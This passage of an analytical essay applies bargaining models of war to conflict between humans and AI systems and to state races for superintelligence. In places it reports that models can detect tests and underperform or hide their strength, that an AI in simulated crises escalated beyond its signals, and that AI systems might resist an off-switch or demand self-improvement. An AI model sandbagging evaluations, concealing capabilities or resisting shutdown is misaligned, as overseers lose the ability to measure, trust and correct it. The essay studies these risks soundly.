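Hammond and colleagues add that conflict could even get worse as AI improves. They compare advanced AI systems to adults, who can stop children from fighting but still fight among themselves. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) shows one way strategic skill can make signals less reliable. In 21 simulated nuclear crises, Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but it went further than it had signalled 70% of the time at middle levels and 60% at high levels. An opponent that had learned to trust its early signals would have been badly misled later, though a more capable opponent might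 have been harder to fool.

Better information can also hurt the side that has it. Suppose an AI adviser can prove how strong a defender is. If it always does so when the defender is strong, an attacker will take its silence as a sign of weakness. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) proves that in some games the defender is worse off with a well-informed AI adviser than with none. The defender would do better if the adviser could bind itself in advance to reveal nothing. Otherwise, everyone will expect it to speak whenever speaking would help.

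### Are proof and commitment part of being capable?

Optimists can reply that proving facts and making binding promises are capabilities too, so AI systems that become better at everything should become better at these. Clifton and his co-authors accept much of this. According to them, agents that can make conditional disclosures and commitments always have an efficient equilibrium available, even if they begin with secrets. If such agents still fail to share what they know, it must be because sharing it is not feasible. The two sides then disagree mainly about when AI systems will have these abilities and how well the abilities will work, although agents could make incompatible commitments even if both abilities were perfect.

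The two abilities also depend on each other. *Conditional Recall* (2025) describes a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow identified in markets for information. A buyer wants to inspect information before paying for it, but after inspecting it no longer needs to pay. Similarly, if a state shows a rival its secret weapon so that they can agree on the odds, the rival may use the knowledge to build a defence. Showing the weapon is safe only if the rival can bind itself not to do this.

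AI systems might have an advantage here. Hammond and colleagues suggest that an AI system could commit to erasing whatever it learned, while people cannot forget at will. They also note that software agents could in theory read each other's code, but that nobody had found a practical use for this as of 2025.

An agent can improve its inference by itself, but its ability to prove claims and make credible promises depends partly on the other side. A proof works only if the other side can check it, and a promise prevents a war only if the other side has reason to believe it. A superintelligent AI system might therefore be unable to reassure a human government, even if it was telling the truth and intended to keep its word.

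## The view that advanced AI makes these causes worse

Some writers expect advanced AI to strengthen the causes of war. The two clearest statements of this view use the bargaining model. The philosopher Goldstein (2025) applies it to humans and AI systems in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, and Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, applies it to rival states in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*.

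Goldstein's argument is about AI systems that have goals in conflict with human goals, can plan around an opponent's decisions, and are roughly as powerful as humanity, so they are strong enough to fight but could still lose. They would not need a government, because enough of them could act together as rebels do in a civil war. The model would not apply to much more powerful systems, which would lose almost nothing by fighting, just as it does not apply to people who step on anthills. A reader of Goldstein's LessWrong post introducing the paper objected that AI might be more like a hurricane, which nobody can negotiate with.

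### Disagreement about the odds

Two sides can disagree somewhat about their odds of winning and still reach a deal. In Goldstein's version of the model, war destroys a share d of the prize. If d is 20%, there is a division both sides prefer to war as long as their estimates of their own chances add up to less than 125%. At 125%, their combined expected gains from fighting would equal the whole prize (0.8 × 125% = 100%).

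Goldstein thinks humans and AI systems are unusually likely to exceed such a limit. Existing tests measure AI capabilities poorly, and nobody knows how to convert a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of winning a war. There has been no earlier war between humans and AI to learn from, and the fighting might be mostly over data and networks, while biological weapons might be useless against one side. AI systems are also opaque because developers train them instead of programming the systems' plans directly, so their behavior in unfamiliar situations is hard to predict.

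More recent work suggests that measurement is still poor. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and describe assessments of its capabilities as imprecise and often wrong. They also report that leading models can frequently recognise a test and sometimes change their behaviour in response. A system that expected a conflict could use this ability to hide its strength, so better reasoning could make private information harder to uncover. Because cyberattacks can be secret, a state might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its systems and knew more about its weaknesses than it did.

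But two sides can find a war hard to predict without disagreeing about the odds. Suppose humans and AI systems both think the AI side's chance of winning is either 30% or 70%, with equal probability. Each side then values war as if the odds were even. If d is 20%, each expects 40% of the prize from fighting, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than 40%. Shared uncertainty leaves the bargaining range as wide as it would be if both sides knew the odds were even.

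Goldstein anticipates this objection and gives three reasons to expect disagreement anyway. Humans and AI systems may analyse the same data in different ways. Humans may be overconfident, because many will keep seeing AI systems as obedient tools. And bluffing may work better when nobody has a good estimate to check it against.

Better reasoning could correct the overconfidence, which is a mistake. If humans thought they were certain to win, they would demand at least 80% of the prize in the example above, and the AI side would accept the remaining 20% only if it put its own chance of winning at 25% or less. Bluffing would remain, because even perfect reasoners can gain by bluffing each other. Different methods of analysis raise the same difficulty as different priors. The two sides could compare their forecasts of other events to see whose methods worked better, but those methods might not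 work as well for a kind of war that nobody had fought before.

### Growth in AI power

Even if both sides agreed on their current odds of winning, humans would expect AI systems to become stronger and might start a preventive war. AI systems that foresaw this might attack first. Goldstein's examples of preventive attacks include Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor, meant to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons.

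Goldstein gives three reasons to expect AI power to grow. Research on scaling laws has found that language models become predictably more accurate as developers use more data and computing power. Some abilities have appeared suddenly as models grew larger. AI systems may also help design better ones, which could speed up each further round of improvement. He considers sudden jumps especially dangerous because they leave the weakening side little time to build up its own strength, find allies or negotiate.

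The evidence for the last of these has strengthened since he wrote. Rendall and colleagues say that AI coding agents already have a crucial role in AI engineering, and that the early stages of self-reinforcing improvement are arguably visible. The American think tank IFP likewise found empirical support, in a 2026 report, for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research. How much such automation would accelerate AI capabilities is less clear.

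Military power may also grow more slowly than AI capabilities. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Fearon points out that even a brilliant weapon design needs factories, and that an army has to make thousands of decisions before it can use the weapon. These delays could turn a jump in AI capabilities into a slower shift in the odds of winning a war, giving the two sides longer to adjust.

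### When a concession changes the balance of power

In some disputes, making a concession shifts power to the other side. Goldstein mentions the Golan Heights in the 1967 Six-Day War, where holding the high ground would give either side a military advantage afterwards. He expects humans and AI systems to have similar disputes over whether humans should have an off-switch for AI systems and whether AI systems should have a right to improve themselves.

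Suppose humans and an AI side have even chances of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of the prize, so the AI side expects 40% of the prize from fighting. Humans offer it half the prize if it accepts an off-switch. The switch would cut the AI side's chance of winning to, say, 10%, and its expected share from war to 8%. Humans could then demand most of their concession back. If the AI side foresees this, it will refuse the offer, even though it would prefer half the prize to a war. Offering it 60% would not help, because humans could take that back too.

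A right to self-improvement would reverse the roles, since the AI side would become stronger and humans would fear that it would demand new terms. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise, because even a limited right would still shift power somewhat.

However, limited shifts in power may be manageable. Goldstein himself cites a 1996 paper in which Fearon argues that rational agents may still be able to avoid war by bargaining if power shifts continuously. Fearon's paper is about bargaining over things that affect future bargaining power, and an off-switch or a right to self-improvement would have that effect. AI systems might therefore be allowed to improve in small steps that humans could observe, even if humans would fight to prevent unlimited improvement. An off-switch is harder to introduce gradually, although it could at first cover only some data centres.

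### Keeping a war limited

Goldstein's third cause of war, missing focal points, is about how far a war would spread. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Suppose a side thinks its opponent will hold back with probability q. Holding back is then worth 0.4q and fighting without limits is worth 0.3q + 0.1(1 − q), or 0.1 + 0.2q, so holding back is better only if q is above 0.5.

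Human enemies can often reach that level of confidence without an explicit agreement because of focal points, Schelling's term for solutions that stand out to everyone, such as a shoreline or the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons. AI systems might have no civilians or cities, so humans would have nothing comparable to spare in return for the safety of their own. The data centres that run AI systems might also be inside human cities.

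This could make a war between humans and AI much more destructive, but not necessarily more likely. If both sides expect a total war, they expect it to destroy more of what they are fighting over, which widens the bargaining range.

### States racing for superintelligence

Delaney's September 2025 post is about rivalry between states. Satellites can photograph tanks and show roughly how large a data centre is, but they cannot show what algorithms it runs. He expects this problem to grow if companies keep their best models to themselves for longer. Spies could reduce it. In a later review, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, he says that US companies' security is probably too weak to stop China from following their technical progress. China might still fail to predict what that progress would lead to.

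Delaney is more worried about commitment. A state that breaks a treaty today may lose trade and military partners. But the first state to build superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no other country could constrain it, and it could then ignore its earlier promises. Delaney thinks a state that developed superintelligence alone would more likely than not gain such an advantage. Its rivals would therefore have a reason to attack before it succeeded. He calls this pre-emptive war, but the usual term is preventive war.

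Delaney stresses that rivals would not object to superintelligence in itself. If they could be sure of keeping their sovereignty and sharing in the new wealth, they would much rather accept it than risk a nuclear war.

Delaney reviews a strategy by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who expect states to deter each other from racing to develop AI by threatening attacks that would delay its development. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect this, he thinks there is a 60% chance that its attacks would delay American AI development by at least six months. Together, these estimates imply a 42% chance of such attacks. The attacks could be cyberattacks or covert sabotage, so this is not the probability of a war.

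Fearon himself doubts that superintelligence would give a state this much power. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he argues that a state with well-protected nuclear weapons would remain dangerous to invade, however advanced its enemy's AI. North Korea is far weaker than the United States, yet its nuclear weapons protect it from invasion. Destroying all of a country's nuclear weapons at once would require thousands of uncertain steps to go right, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop someone from smuggling a bomb into a city.

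If Fearon is right, a state with superintelligence would still have reason to keep at least its most important promises to nuclear-armed rivals. But Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, points out that leaders act on what they believe. A state might attack because it wrongly feared that its nuclear weapons would soon be useless.

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that the probability of preventive war is low in absolute terms. They also think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. Delaney worries mainly about an attack by the state that is behind, but the leading state could also expect to lose relative power as others catch up.

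### Intelligence, speed and secrecy

Much of this pessimism depends on how secret AI capabilities are and how quickly they improve, not on how well the systems reason. If two states had brilliant AI systems, but everyone knew exactly what the systems could do and that they would not improve, neither Delaney's two arguments nor Goldstein's argument from growing power would apply. A much less intelligent system could be more dangerous if it was improving quickly and in secret.

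Researchers disagree about whether speed or secrecy is worse. In her chapter, Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which states are unsure what their rivals have or intend, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage argues in the same volume that speed is dangerous because it encourages companies and states to neglect safety. The two views are compatible if a fast race also makes states more secretive.

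Reasoning ability still has indirect effects. AI systems that are good at research could cause the rapid growth that Goldstein fears. Better advice could make leaders more aware of a coming shift in power. Rendall and colleagues suggest that politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes them less likely to start a preventive war over it. A leader with an excellent AI adviser might take the threat seriously and have a stronger reason to attack. Delaney likewise warns that transparency could backfire if learning more about a rival's progress made a state more worried.

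### Proposed remedies

To reduce disagreement about the odds, Goldstein recommends better tests of military capabilities, more research into how AI systems work internally, and war games that involve AI. He also suggests designing AI systems to analyse evidence more as humans do. Delaney recommends more transparency between states, even though it could backfire. Rendall and colleagues think AI itself could help by monitoring arms control agreements. However, AI systems often have both civilian and military uses, and Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that inspectors would therefore have to look into a state's military and economic secrets.

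Delaney also hopes that AI will lead to much better lie detection, which could show whether leaders intend to keep a treaty. But a leader who passed the test might later change their mind or be replaced. *Demonstrating Restraint* calls this the type shift problem and describes it as especially serious when a state is about to gain far more power than any of its leaders has ever had.

Delaney also proposes that a state build its AI to refuse to help dominate other countries, so that the state's restraint would not depend on the intentions of future leaders. In his later review, he adds that the AI would have to block attempts to create a successor without this safeguard. *Demonstrating Restraint* identifies several obstacles. Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and people with access to a model can cheaply retrain it to comply. Rivals would need evidence that no secret system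 existed elsewhere. A state could also use an AI's harmless-looking scientific discoveries to build weapons. And an AI that resisted changes to its safeguards would be harder to correct if its developers had made a mistake.

A partial guarantee might still be enough. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States will gain one if so, and a 50% chance that the United States would then use that advantage to destroy the rival's sovereignty. The rival would see a 12.5% risk of losing its sovereignty. If reassurance cuts the last chance to 20%, that risk falls to 5%, which the rival may prefer to the dangers of a war.

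To address shifts in power, Goldstein proposes limiting the growth of AI capabilities and preventing AI systems from improving other AI systems. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a version of this for states, which would halt the development of superintelligence until it could be done safely. States might break such an agreement, but *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a game-theoretic model to show that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest, though only if the expected harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence exceeds the expected benefits of supremacy. The paper finds that the scope for a moratorium currently appears limited. In the dispute between humans and AI over self-improvement, AI systems would oppose a limit on growth, so it would be easier to impose before they were strong enough to resist.

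Goldstein's other remedies would make peace more valuable to AI systems and give the two sides more in common. AI systems could have property and contract rights so that they could trade with humans. They could also take part in democratic government, since democracies rarely fight each other. He also suggests giving AI systems a territory of their own, such as Antarctica, to create a clear boundary that both sides could respect. But a secure base would make them stronger, so humans might fear this concession for the same reason they might fear a right to self-improvement.

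## Can a rival's strength and resolve be made known?

Most of these remedies assume that rivals can learn each other's strength and resolve. Fearon showed that good reasoning is not enough for that, using a model in which one side does not know the other's cost of fighting.

### A risk worth taking

A and B both know that A would win a war with probability p = 0.5 and that A's cost of fighting is c_A = 0.1. B's cost, c_B, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.4, and only B knows its value. A demands a share x of the prize, and B either accepts the remaining 1 − x or fights.

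War is worth 0.5 − c_B to B, so B fights if c_B is less than x − 0.5. The chance of war is therefore (x − 0.5) ÷ 0.4. A gets x if B accepts and 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 if B fights. The table gives A's expected payoff from several demands, and what it would be if war reduced A's payoff by 0.3 instead of 0.1.

| A's demand | Chance of war | A's expected payoff if c_A = 0.1 | A's expected payoff if c_A = 0.3 |
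|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.55 | 12.5% | 0.531 | 0.506 |
| 0.60 | 25% | 0.550 | 0.500 |
| 0.65 | 37.5% | 0.556 | 0.481 |
| 0.70 | 50% | 0.550 | 0.450 |

If A's cost of war is 0.1, A does best to demand 0.65 and accept a 37.5% chance of war. Demanding slightly more would gain A a little if B still accepted, but would lose the deal if B had been only just willing to accept. At 0.65, the expected gain and loss from such an increase are equal. A could avoid any risk of war by demanding 0.5, which B would accept whatever its own cost, but A would then get 0.5 instead of an expected 0.556. A flawless reasoner in A's position would therefore also demand 0.65 and accept the risk of war.

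If war costs A 0.3, its best demand falls to 0.55 and the risk of war to 12.5%. If war costs A 0.4 or more, A demands only 0.5 and there is no war. So anything that lowers only A's cost of war, such as replacing its soldiers with machines, makes A more willing to risk war. If every cost in the example were halved, including the range of possible costs for B, A would demand 0.575 and the risk would still be 37.5%. Fearon proves that, for a broad range of beliefs about B's cost, some risk of war remains whenever A's own cost is low enough.

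The risk would disappear if A knew c_B, because A would then demand 0.5 + c_B, the most B would accept, and would get 0.7 on average. But B is better off hiding a high cost of war. If its cost is 0.3, B keeps 0.35 when A demands 0.65, but would keep only 0.2 if A knew that cost.

### Why talk changes nothing

Fearon then lets B make any statement it likes before A chooses its demand. He proves that A makes the same demand whatever B says, and that the risk of war stays the same. The proof assumes that A does not pick its demand at random, but he suspects that the result holds without this assumption.

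A cannot let its demand depend on what B says. Suppose one statement led A to demand 0.55 and another led it to demand 0.65. If B intended to accept A's demand, it would always make the first statement, whatever its real cost. B would make the second only if it was going to fight anyway, so a demand of 0.65 would be certain to bring war. A would not demand 0.65, because it could get more by asking for 0.5.

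Fearon finds the same problem in July 1914. Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador on 21 July that his government would not stand for threats or military action against Serbia. This was true, but German leaders knew that Russia would have said it even if it were not. Three days earlier the German foreign secretary had written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

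The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, also had something to hide. He avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, because he did not want to reveal how firmly Germany was backing Austria or make Germany look like the aggressor. As a result, the British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when it was already harder for Germany and Austria to back down.

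Cheap talk can be useful in some kinds of bargaining. In Fearon's model, one state makes a final offer and tries to keep all the savings from avoiding a war. *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve* (Trager, 2013) analyses a similar model in which both sides share those savings, and finds that a state can make itself look more willing to fight simply by demanding more. This works only if a believable high demand may still fail to get a good outcome. Otherwise, an irresolute state would make the same demand.

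### Signals that can start a war

A state can also back its words with actions. Fearon lists building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad, and making public commitments that would hurt a leader politically if broken. An action reveals resolve only if a less resolved state would be unwilling to copy it. Actions that create a real risk of war often meet this condition, because a resolute state fears war less.

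For example, B could mobilise its army to persuade A to reduce its demand from 0.65 to 0.5. Mobilising also creates a risk r that war breaks out before the two sides can settle. If B's cost of war is 0.35, it would get 0.35 by accepting the original demand and 0.15 by fighting. By mobilising, it expects 0.5 × (1 − r) + 0.15r, or 0.5 − 0.35r, so B gains by bluffing unless r is above about 43%. If B's cost is only 0.05, it would get 0.45 by fighting, so it would rather fight than accept the original demand. By mobilising, it expects 0.5 − 0.05r, which is more than 0.45 unless war is certain. Mobilising can therefore prove that B is resolute only if it is at least about 43% likely to start a war.

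Fearon concludes that costly signals do not generally remove the risk of war by miscalculation and may even increase it. In 1914, leaders believed that striking first would bring a large advantage, so relatively few costly signals were enough to commit both sides to war. States may also use war itself as a signal. A small nation may fight a losing war to show that it is hard to subjugate, and a rising power may fight to prove that it is stronger than others realise.

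### Strength that disclosure would weaken

In 1904 Russia was nearly certain that it would defeat Japan, which was a mistake about strength rather than resolve. Japan had repeatedly offered compromises over Korea and Manchuria during 1903, and Fearon reports that almost all historians who have studied the case carefully think Japan would have settled if Russia had been willing to. The Tsar did not want a war in Asia either, but he made no real concessions because he and his advisers did not think Japan would dare attack.

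Some invented numbers illustrate the gap. If Russia thought it had a 95% chance of winning and war would cost each side 10% of the prize, Russia would give up at most 15% of the prize. Japan put its chance at about 50% if it attacked immediately, so it would want at least 40%.

Japan could not close this gap by telling the truth, because Russia would not have believed general claims and could have used a detailed war plan to prepare. Suppose that revealing the plan would have cut Japan's chance of winning from 50% to 30%. The two sides would then have agreed on the odds, and Japan could have got between 20% and 40% of the prize in a settlement. Even the best of these settlements would have been worth no more to Japan than attacking at once.

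Britain, which had recently become Japan's ally, knew much more about Japanese strength than the other European powers did. Japan could therefore share its secrets, but doing so was much more dangerous with an enemy than with an ally.

### When silence is a sign of weakness

The cheap-talk result no longer applies if B can prove its claims. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that being able to prove a claim can be enough to make people reveal the truth, even when they would rather hide it. Economists call this unraveling.

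Suppose that B's chance of winning is equally likely to be 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%, and that war would cost each side 10% of the prize. A offers B a share equal to its best estimate of B's chance, which splits the savings from peace equally. If B proves nothing, A estimates 50% and offers that. But if B's chance is 80%, it would do better to prove it and get 80%. A can foresee this, so it takes silence to mean 20%, 40% or 60%, and lowers its offer to 40%. B would then also prove a chance of 60%, which lowers the offer for silence to 30%, so B would prove a chance of 40% too. In the end B stays silent only if its chance is 20%, so A knows B's chance even when B proves nothing.

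This does not require either side to trust the other or B to be honest by nature. If AI systems made proof easy and reliable, many secrets about strength might become known without anyone being forced to reveal them.

But this works only if A is sure that B could have proved any strength it had. Suppose there is a 50% chance that B has no means of proof. A strong B might then be silent because it cannot prove anything, so A would estimate a silent B's chance of winning at about 43% on average. A B that could prove a 40% chance would now stay silent to get the better offer. A B with an 80% chance and no means of proof would also be offered 43%, but it would fight because it could expect 70% from a war after costs. AI systems whose workings are hard to interpret may often have no means of proof either.

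Unraveling can also fail because proof is costly, and in Fearon's model even a tiny cost would be enough to prevent it. If B proved that its cost of war was 0.05, A would demand 0.55 and leave B with 0.45, the same as B would get by fighting. B would therefore gain nothing from the proof. B has an incentive to prove its resolve only if it expects to share in the savings from peace.

A third problem is that the same evidence may expose a vulnerability. DiGiovanni and Clifton start from the earlier $100 game, in which B has a 70% chance of winning if strong and 30% if weak. A thinks there is a 25% chance that B is strong, so it offers $10, which only a weak B accepts. DiGiovanni and Clifton add that B has a weak point in one of two places, and that A could attack it by surprise whether or not there is a war.

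Suppose that attacking the right place gains A $5 and costs B $15, while attacking the wrong place costs A $10. A would lose $2.50 on average by guessing, so it does not attack. But inspectors who came to check B's strength would also discover the weak point. After inspecting a strong B, A would offer it $50 and then make the sneak attack, leaving B with $35. A strong B expects $50 from a war, so it does better to refuse inspection and fight. A knows that a strong B has this reason to refuse, so refusal no longer proves that B is weak.

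B would not have this problem if it could prove its strength without revealing its weak point. Clifton and his co-authors think agents will often be willing to disclose part of what they know when they would refuse to disclose all of it. But it may be hard to limit what the other side learns, since inspectors who count B's forces will probably also see where those forces are.

### Disclosure with conditions

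When B cannot separate the two facts, it could agree to inspection only if A first bound itself not to exploit the weak point. A could also promise to pay B $70 if the inspectors find it strong and $10 if they find it weak. A strong B then gets $70 instead of the $50 it expects from a war, and a weak B gets the same $10 as before. A keeps $30 a quarter of the time and $90 otherwise, an average of $75. Without inspection, A expects only $70, because its offer leads to war if B is strong.

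DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a general version of this result. In their model, each player chooses a commitment device that determines what the player reveals and does, based on the other players' devices. The players can all choose devices that commit them to reveal their secrets to each other and carry out an agreed deal if all the devices match. If one player chooses a different device, the others tell that player nothing and punish it as severely as they can.

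Under the theorem, any outcome that the players could achieve together can be an equilibrium if it gives each player, whatever its secret, at least as much as it could expect while the others were punishing it. These outcomes include peaceful deals that waste nothing, even some that would be impossible if players could lie about their secrets.

The theorem rests on strong assumptions:

- Players start with the same prior beliefs about each other's secrets.
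- Nobody can fake a disclosure.
- Each device can read the others, and its commitments are binding.
- The players can all see a random signal that they trust, which they use to draw lots.

The players do not need a mediator or a world government. But the theorem shows only that a peaceful equilibrium exists, not that the players will choose it. Wasteful outcomes can also be equilibria, and different players may consider different peaceful deals fair.

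The devices in the proof also cooperate only with devices that match them exactly. Two AI systems with equally peaceful policies could punish each other because their developers wrote the policies differently. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore designed a program that simulates the other program to check how it behaves, instead of checking whether its code is identical. The other program may also be simulating this one, and the two could go on forever, so at each step the program has a small chance of disclosing and cooperating without checking. This makes it slightly exploitable, but DiGiovanni and Clifton show that the most a player can gain by exploiting it shrinks as that chance gets smaller.

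This would be difficult in practice. An agent that shares its code has to show that it really runs that code, and the code may reveal the secrets it is meant to protect. One remedy is to put the inspecting copies described earlier in a sealed box that deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything the other side has refused to disclose. A neural network's commitments may also be hard to find in its internal settings, so AI systems trained by rival developers might be unable to read each other unless the developers had planned for it. DiGiovanni and Clifton say in their 2023 paper that neither human institutions nor AI systems have the transparency and commitment ability that the theorem requires.

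### What negotiation can achieve without proof

Even if neither side can prove its strength or resolve, a well-designed negotiation might get both to reveal what they know. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied the limits of this approach using a seller and a buyer who each know only their own valuation of an object. They asked whether any procedure could ensure that the two trade whenever the buyer values the object more.

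The revelation principle makes it unnecessary to check the endless possible procedures one at a time. Any procedure can be replaced by one in which each person privately reports a value to a coordinator, who then does whatever that person would have done in the original procedure. If someone could gain by lying to the coordinator, their original strategy could not have been their best one. So it is enough to study procedures in which everyone reports honestly.

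Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade between a buyer and a seller if both take part willingly, nobody outside subsidises them, and their possible values overlap. Suppose an object is equally likely to be worth anything from $0 to $100 to each of them. In one of the best procedures, both name a price and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's is higher. A seller who values the object at $40 will then ask for about $52, and a buyer who values it at $60 will offer about $48, so they do not trade even though both could have gained.

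Under this procedure they trade only if the buyer values the object at least $25 more than the seller does. They miss about 44% of worthwhile trades, but these are the least valuable ones, so they lose only about 16% of the possible gains. An outsider could make every worthwhile trade possible by subsidising the negotiation, but the subsidy would have to be about $17, which is as much as the two people would gain on average.

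The proof assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to people regardless of how much money they have or whether they own the object. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2014) instead assume that people want the object more as they get richer. They show that efficient trade is then possible if people's preferences do not depend too strongly on their private information.

War also differs from trade in that two states know some settlement must be better for both than a costly war, while a buyer and a seller may not know whether any deal would benefit them both. In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011), Fey and Ramsay found that whether this makes peace easier to guarantee depends on what the two sides are hiding. Their results cover every way of negotiating, including repeated offers and arbitration, as long as either side can choose war over an agreement.

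If two states are hiding only their costs of war, an arbitrator can keep the peace by giving each a share equal to its chance of winning. In the first example of this section, that means splitting the prize equally. B accepts this split whatever its cost of war, and A prefers 0.5 to the 0.4 it expects from war. However, Fey and Ramsay prove that if costs can be as low as zero, a procedure that always avoids war cannot give a resolute state better terms on average than an irresolute one. Otherwise, the irresolute state would pretend to be resolute. A might also refuse arbitration, because it can expect 0.556 rather than 0.5 by making a demand and risking war.

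Hidden strength is harder to deal with. In the example of the strong or weak B, a negotiation that always avoids war must give B the same expected share in both cases, or a weak B would pretend to be strong. Suppose that war costs each side only $10 instead of $20. A strong B then expects $60 from a war, so A would have to give B at least $60 every time and keep at most $40. But A has a 60% chance of winning on average, so it expects $50 from fighting a B of unknown strength, and no procedure that always avoids war can satisfy both sides.

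At the original cost of $20 each, an equal split would satisfy both sides, since a strong B expects $50 from war and A expects $40. In this example, peace can be guaranteed only if the combined cost of war is at least $30. If the combined cost were lower, a third party would have to add the difference to the prize, so a war costing $10 each would require it to add $10.

Fey and Ramsay give the 1973 Arab-Israeli War as an example of uncertainty about strength. Egypt and Syria had little doubt that Israel would defend itself, but they did not know how well it would respond to a surprise attack on two fronts.

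A brilliant AI mediator could not get around these limits, because they apply to every procedure it might invent. The two sides could get around them if B could safely prove that it was strong. A could then offer $60 or more only when B was strong, and both would do better than by fighting.

### What rivals can verify about AI

Rivals can currently verify more about AI hardware than about what AI systems can do. Delaney pointed out that satellites can show roughly how large a data centre is but not what algorithms it runs. A state can test any model its rival releases publicly, but not one that a company or government keeps private.

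Even with direct tests, it is easier to prove that an AI system is powerful than to prove that it is not. If a model completes a difficult task under controlled conditions, it must be capable of doing so. If it fails, it may lack the ability, the testers may have used it badly, or it may have detected the test and underperformed. Testing could therefore help a strong state get better terms, but it does little to help a state reassure its rivals that it has not built something dangerous.

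A convincing demonstration can also destroy the advantage it is meant to prove, as with Japan's war plan. A state that showed exactly how its AI could break into a rival's networks would tell the rival which weaknesses to repair. If it gave the rival a copy of its best model to examine, the rival could use the model too. No test of a model would show how willing a government was to fight.

### Finding out one's own strength

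States do not always know their own strength either, and may pay to find out through military exercises, weapons tests or proxy wars. In *Learning When to Fight*, Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa (2026) study a model in which B can pay to learn its own strength before A makes a final offer. A does not know whether B has done this.

If it is too difficult for B to learn more about its prospects in war, neither side has private information. A offers B exactly what B can expect from war on average, and B accepts. But this offer also gives B the strongest reason to learn, because it leaves B indifferent between accepting and fighting, so any new information could change its decision. If learning is easy enough, B can therefore gain private information that neither side had at first.

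Gibilisco and colleagues find that the risk of war is highest when learning has a moderate cost. In one case they plot, B never learns and there is no war if learning costs more than about 6% of the prize. Just below that level, B learns about two-thirds of the time and the chance of war is about 33%. As the cost falls further, B learns more often, but the chance of war falls to about 17%.

A adjusts its offer to how many resources B needs to learn its own strength. If B needs few, A expects B to know its strength and offers more to reduce the risk of refusal. If B needs more, it will spend them only if it expects a less generous offer, which it would want to reject if it turned out to be strong. B learns less often in this case, but it is more likely to fight after learning its strength.

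When uncertainty about B's strength is large relative to the cost of war, A sometimes makes a low offer that suits a B that knows its own strength. If B has not learned its strength, it rejects the offer immediately. B might have accepted if it had learned that it was weak, so better self-knowledge can prevent a war as well as cause one.

If AI made it much easier for states to assess their own forces, it could first create a risk of war where there had been none and then reduce that risk as assessment became easier still. But the risk arises in this model only because B learns in secret. Public evidence can reduce the risk. Gibilisco and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Tchaouchev of gunpowder artillery in the fifteenth century, which found that uncertainty about how well cannons worked led to more conflict at first. Everyone then learned from later battles what cannons could do, and conflict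 declined.

### When learning the truth leads to war

Powell objects that private information is a strange explanation for the start of the Second World War in Europe. In the 1930s British and French leaders did not know how much Hitler wanted and made larger and larger concessions in the hope of satisfying him. If uncertainty had caused the war, they would have fought because they mistakenly offered too little, and they would have been willing to give Hitler enough if they had known what he wanted.

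But Britain moved towards war as it became more certain about Hitler's aims. After Germany occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, British leaders grew more confident that Hitler wanted more than they were willing to give. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote to the prime minister that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him".

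The standard model cannot explain this. If B knows everything about A, it should always prefer to concede enough to avoid war, however much that takes. Suppose A has an 80% chance of winning and war would destroy 20% of the prize. A expects 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the prize from fighting, so B can satisfy it with 64% and keep 36%. If B fights, it expects only 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%. By conceding, B gains the whole 20% that war would have destroyed, and this is true whatever A's chance of winning.

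Powell accepts that a German misjudgment of Britain could explain the events of 1939. Britain had given way over Czechoslovakia, so Hitler had reason to doubt that it would fight for Poland. But Powell thinks it is much harder to explain Germany's air offensive and invasion plans in the summer of 1940 this way, because Britain had shown by then that it would fight.

Private information also does not explain well why many civil wars last so long, though it may explain why some of them started. Powell quotes Fearon's later observation that after a few years of fighting, the two sides usually understand each other's abilities, tactics and resolve quite well. Yet of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 lasted at least ten.

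Powell explains such cases as commitment problems. He counts the dispute over Czechoslovakia among those in which a concession strengthens the side that receives it. Britain could not rely on Hitler to stop once he had what he wanted, however well it understood his aims.

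## Can capable actors bind themselves to a settlement?

Knowing a rival's aims does not help if the rival would gain by breaking any agreement. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather leave the other alone than risk dying in a gunfight. They have no secrets from each other, and both would welcome a truce. But without a sheriff to enforce it, neither can trust the truce, because each knows the other would do better by breaking it.

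### When striking first pays

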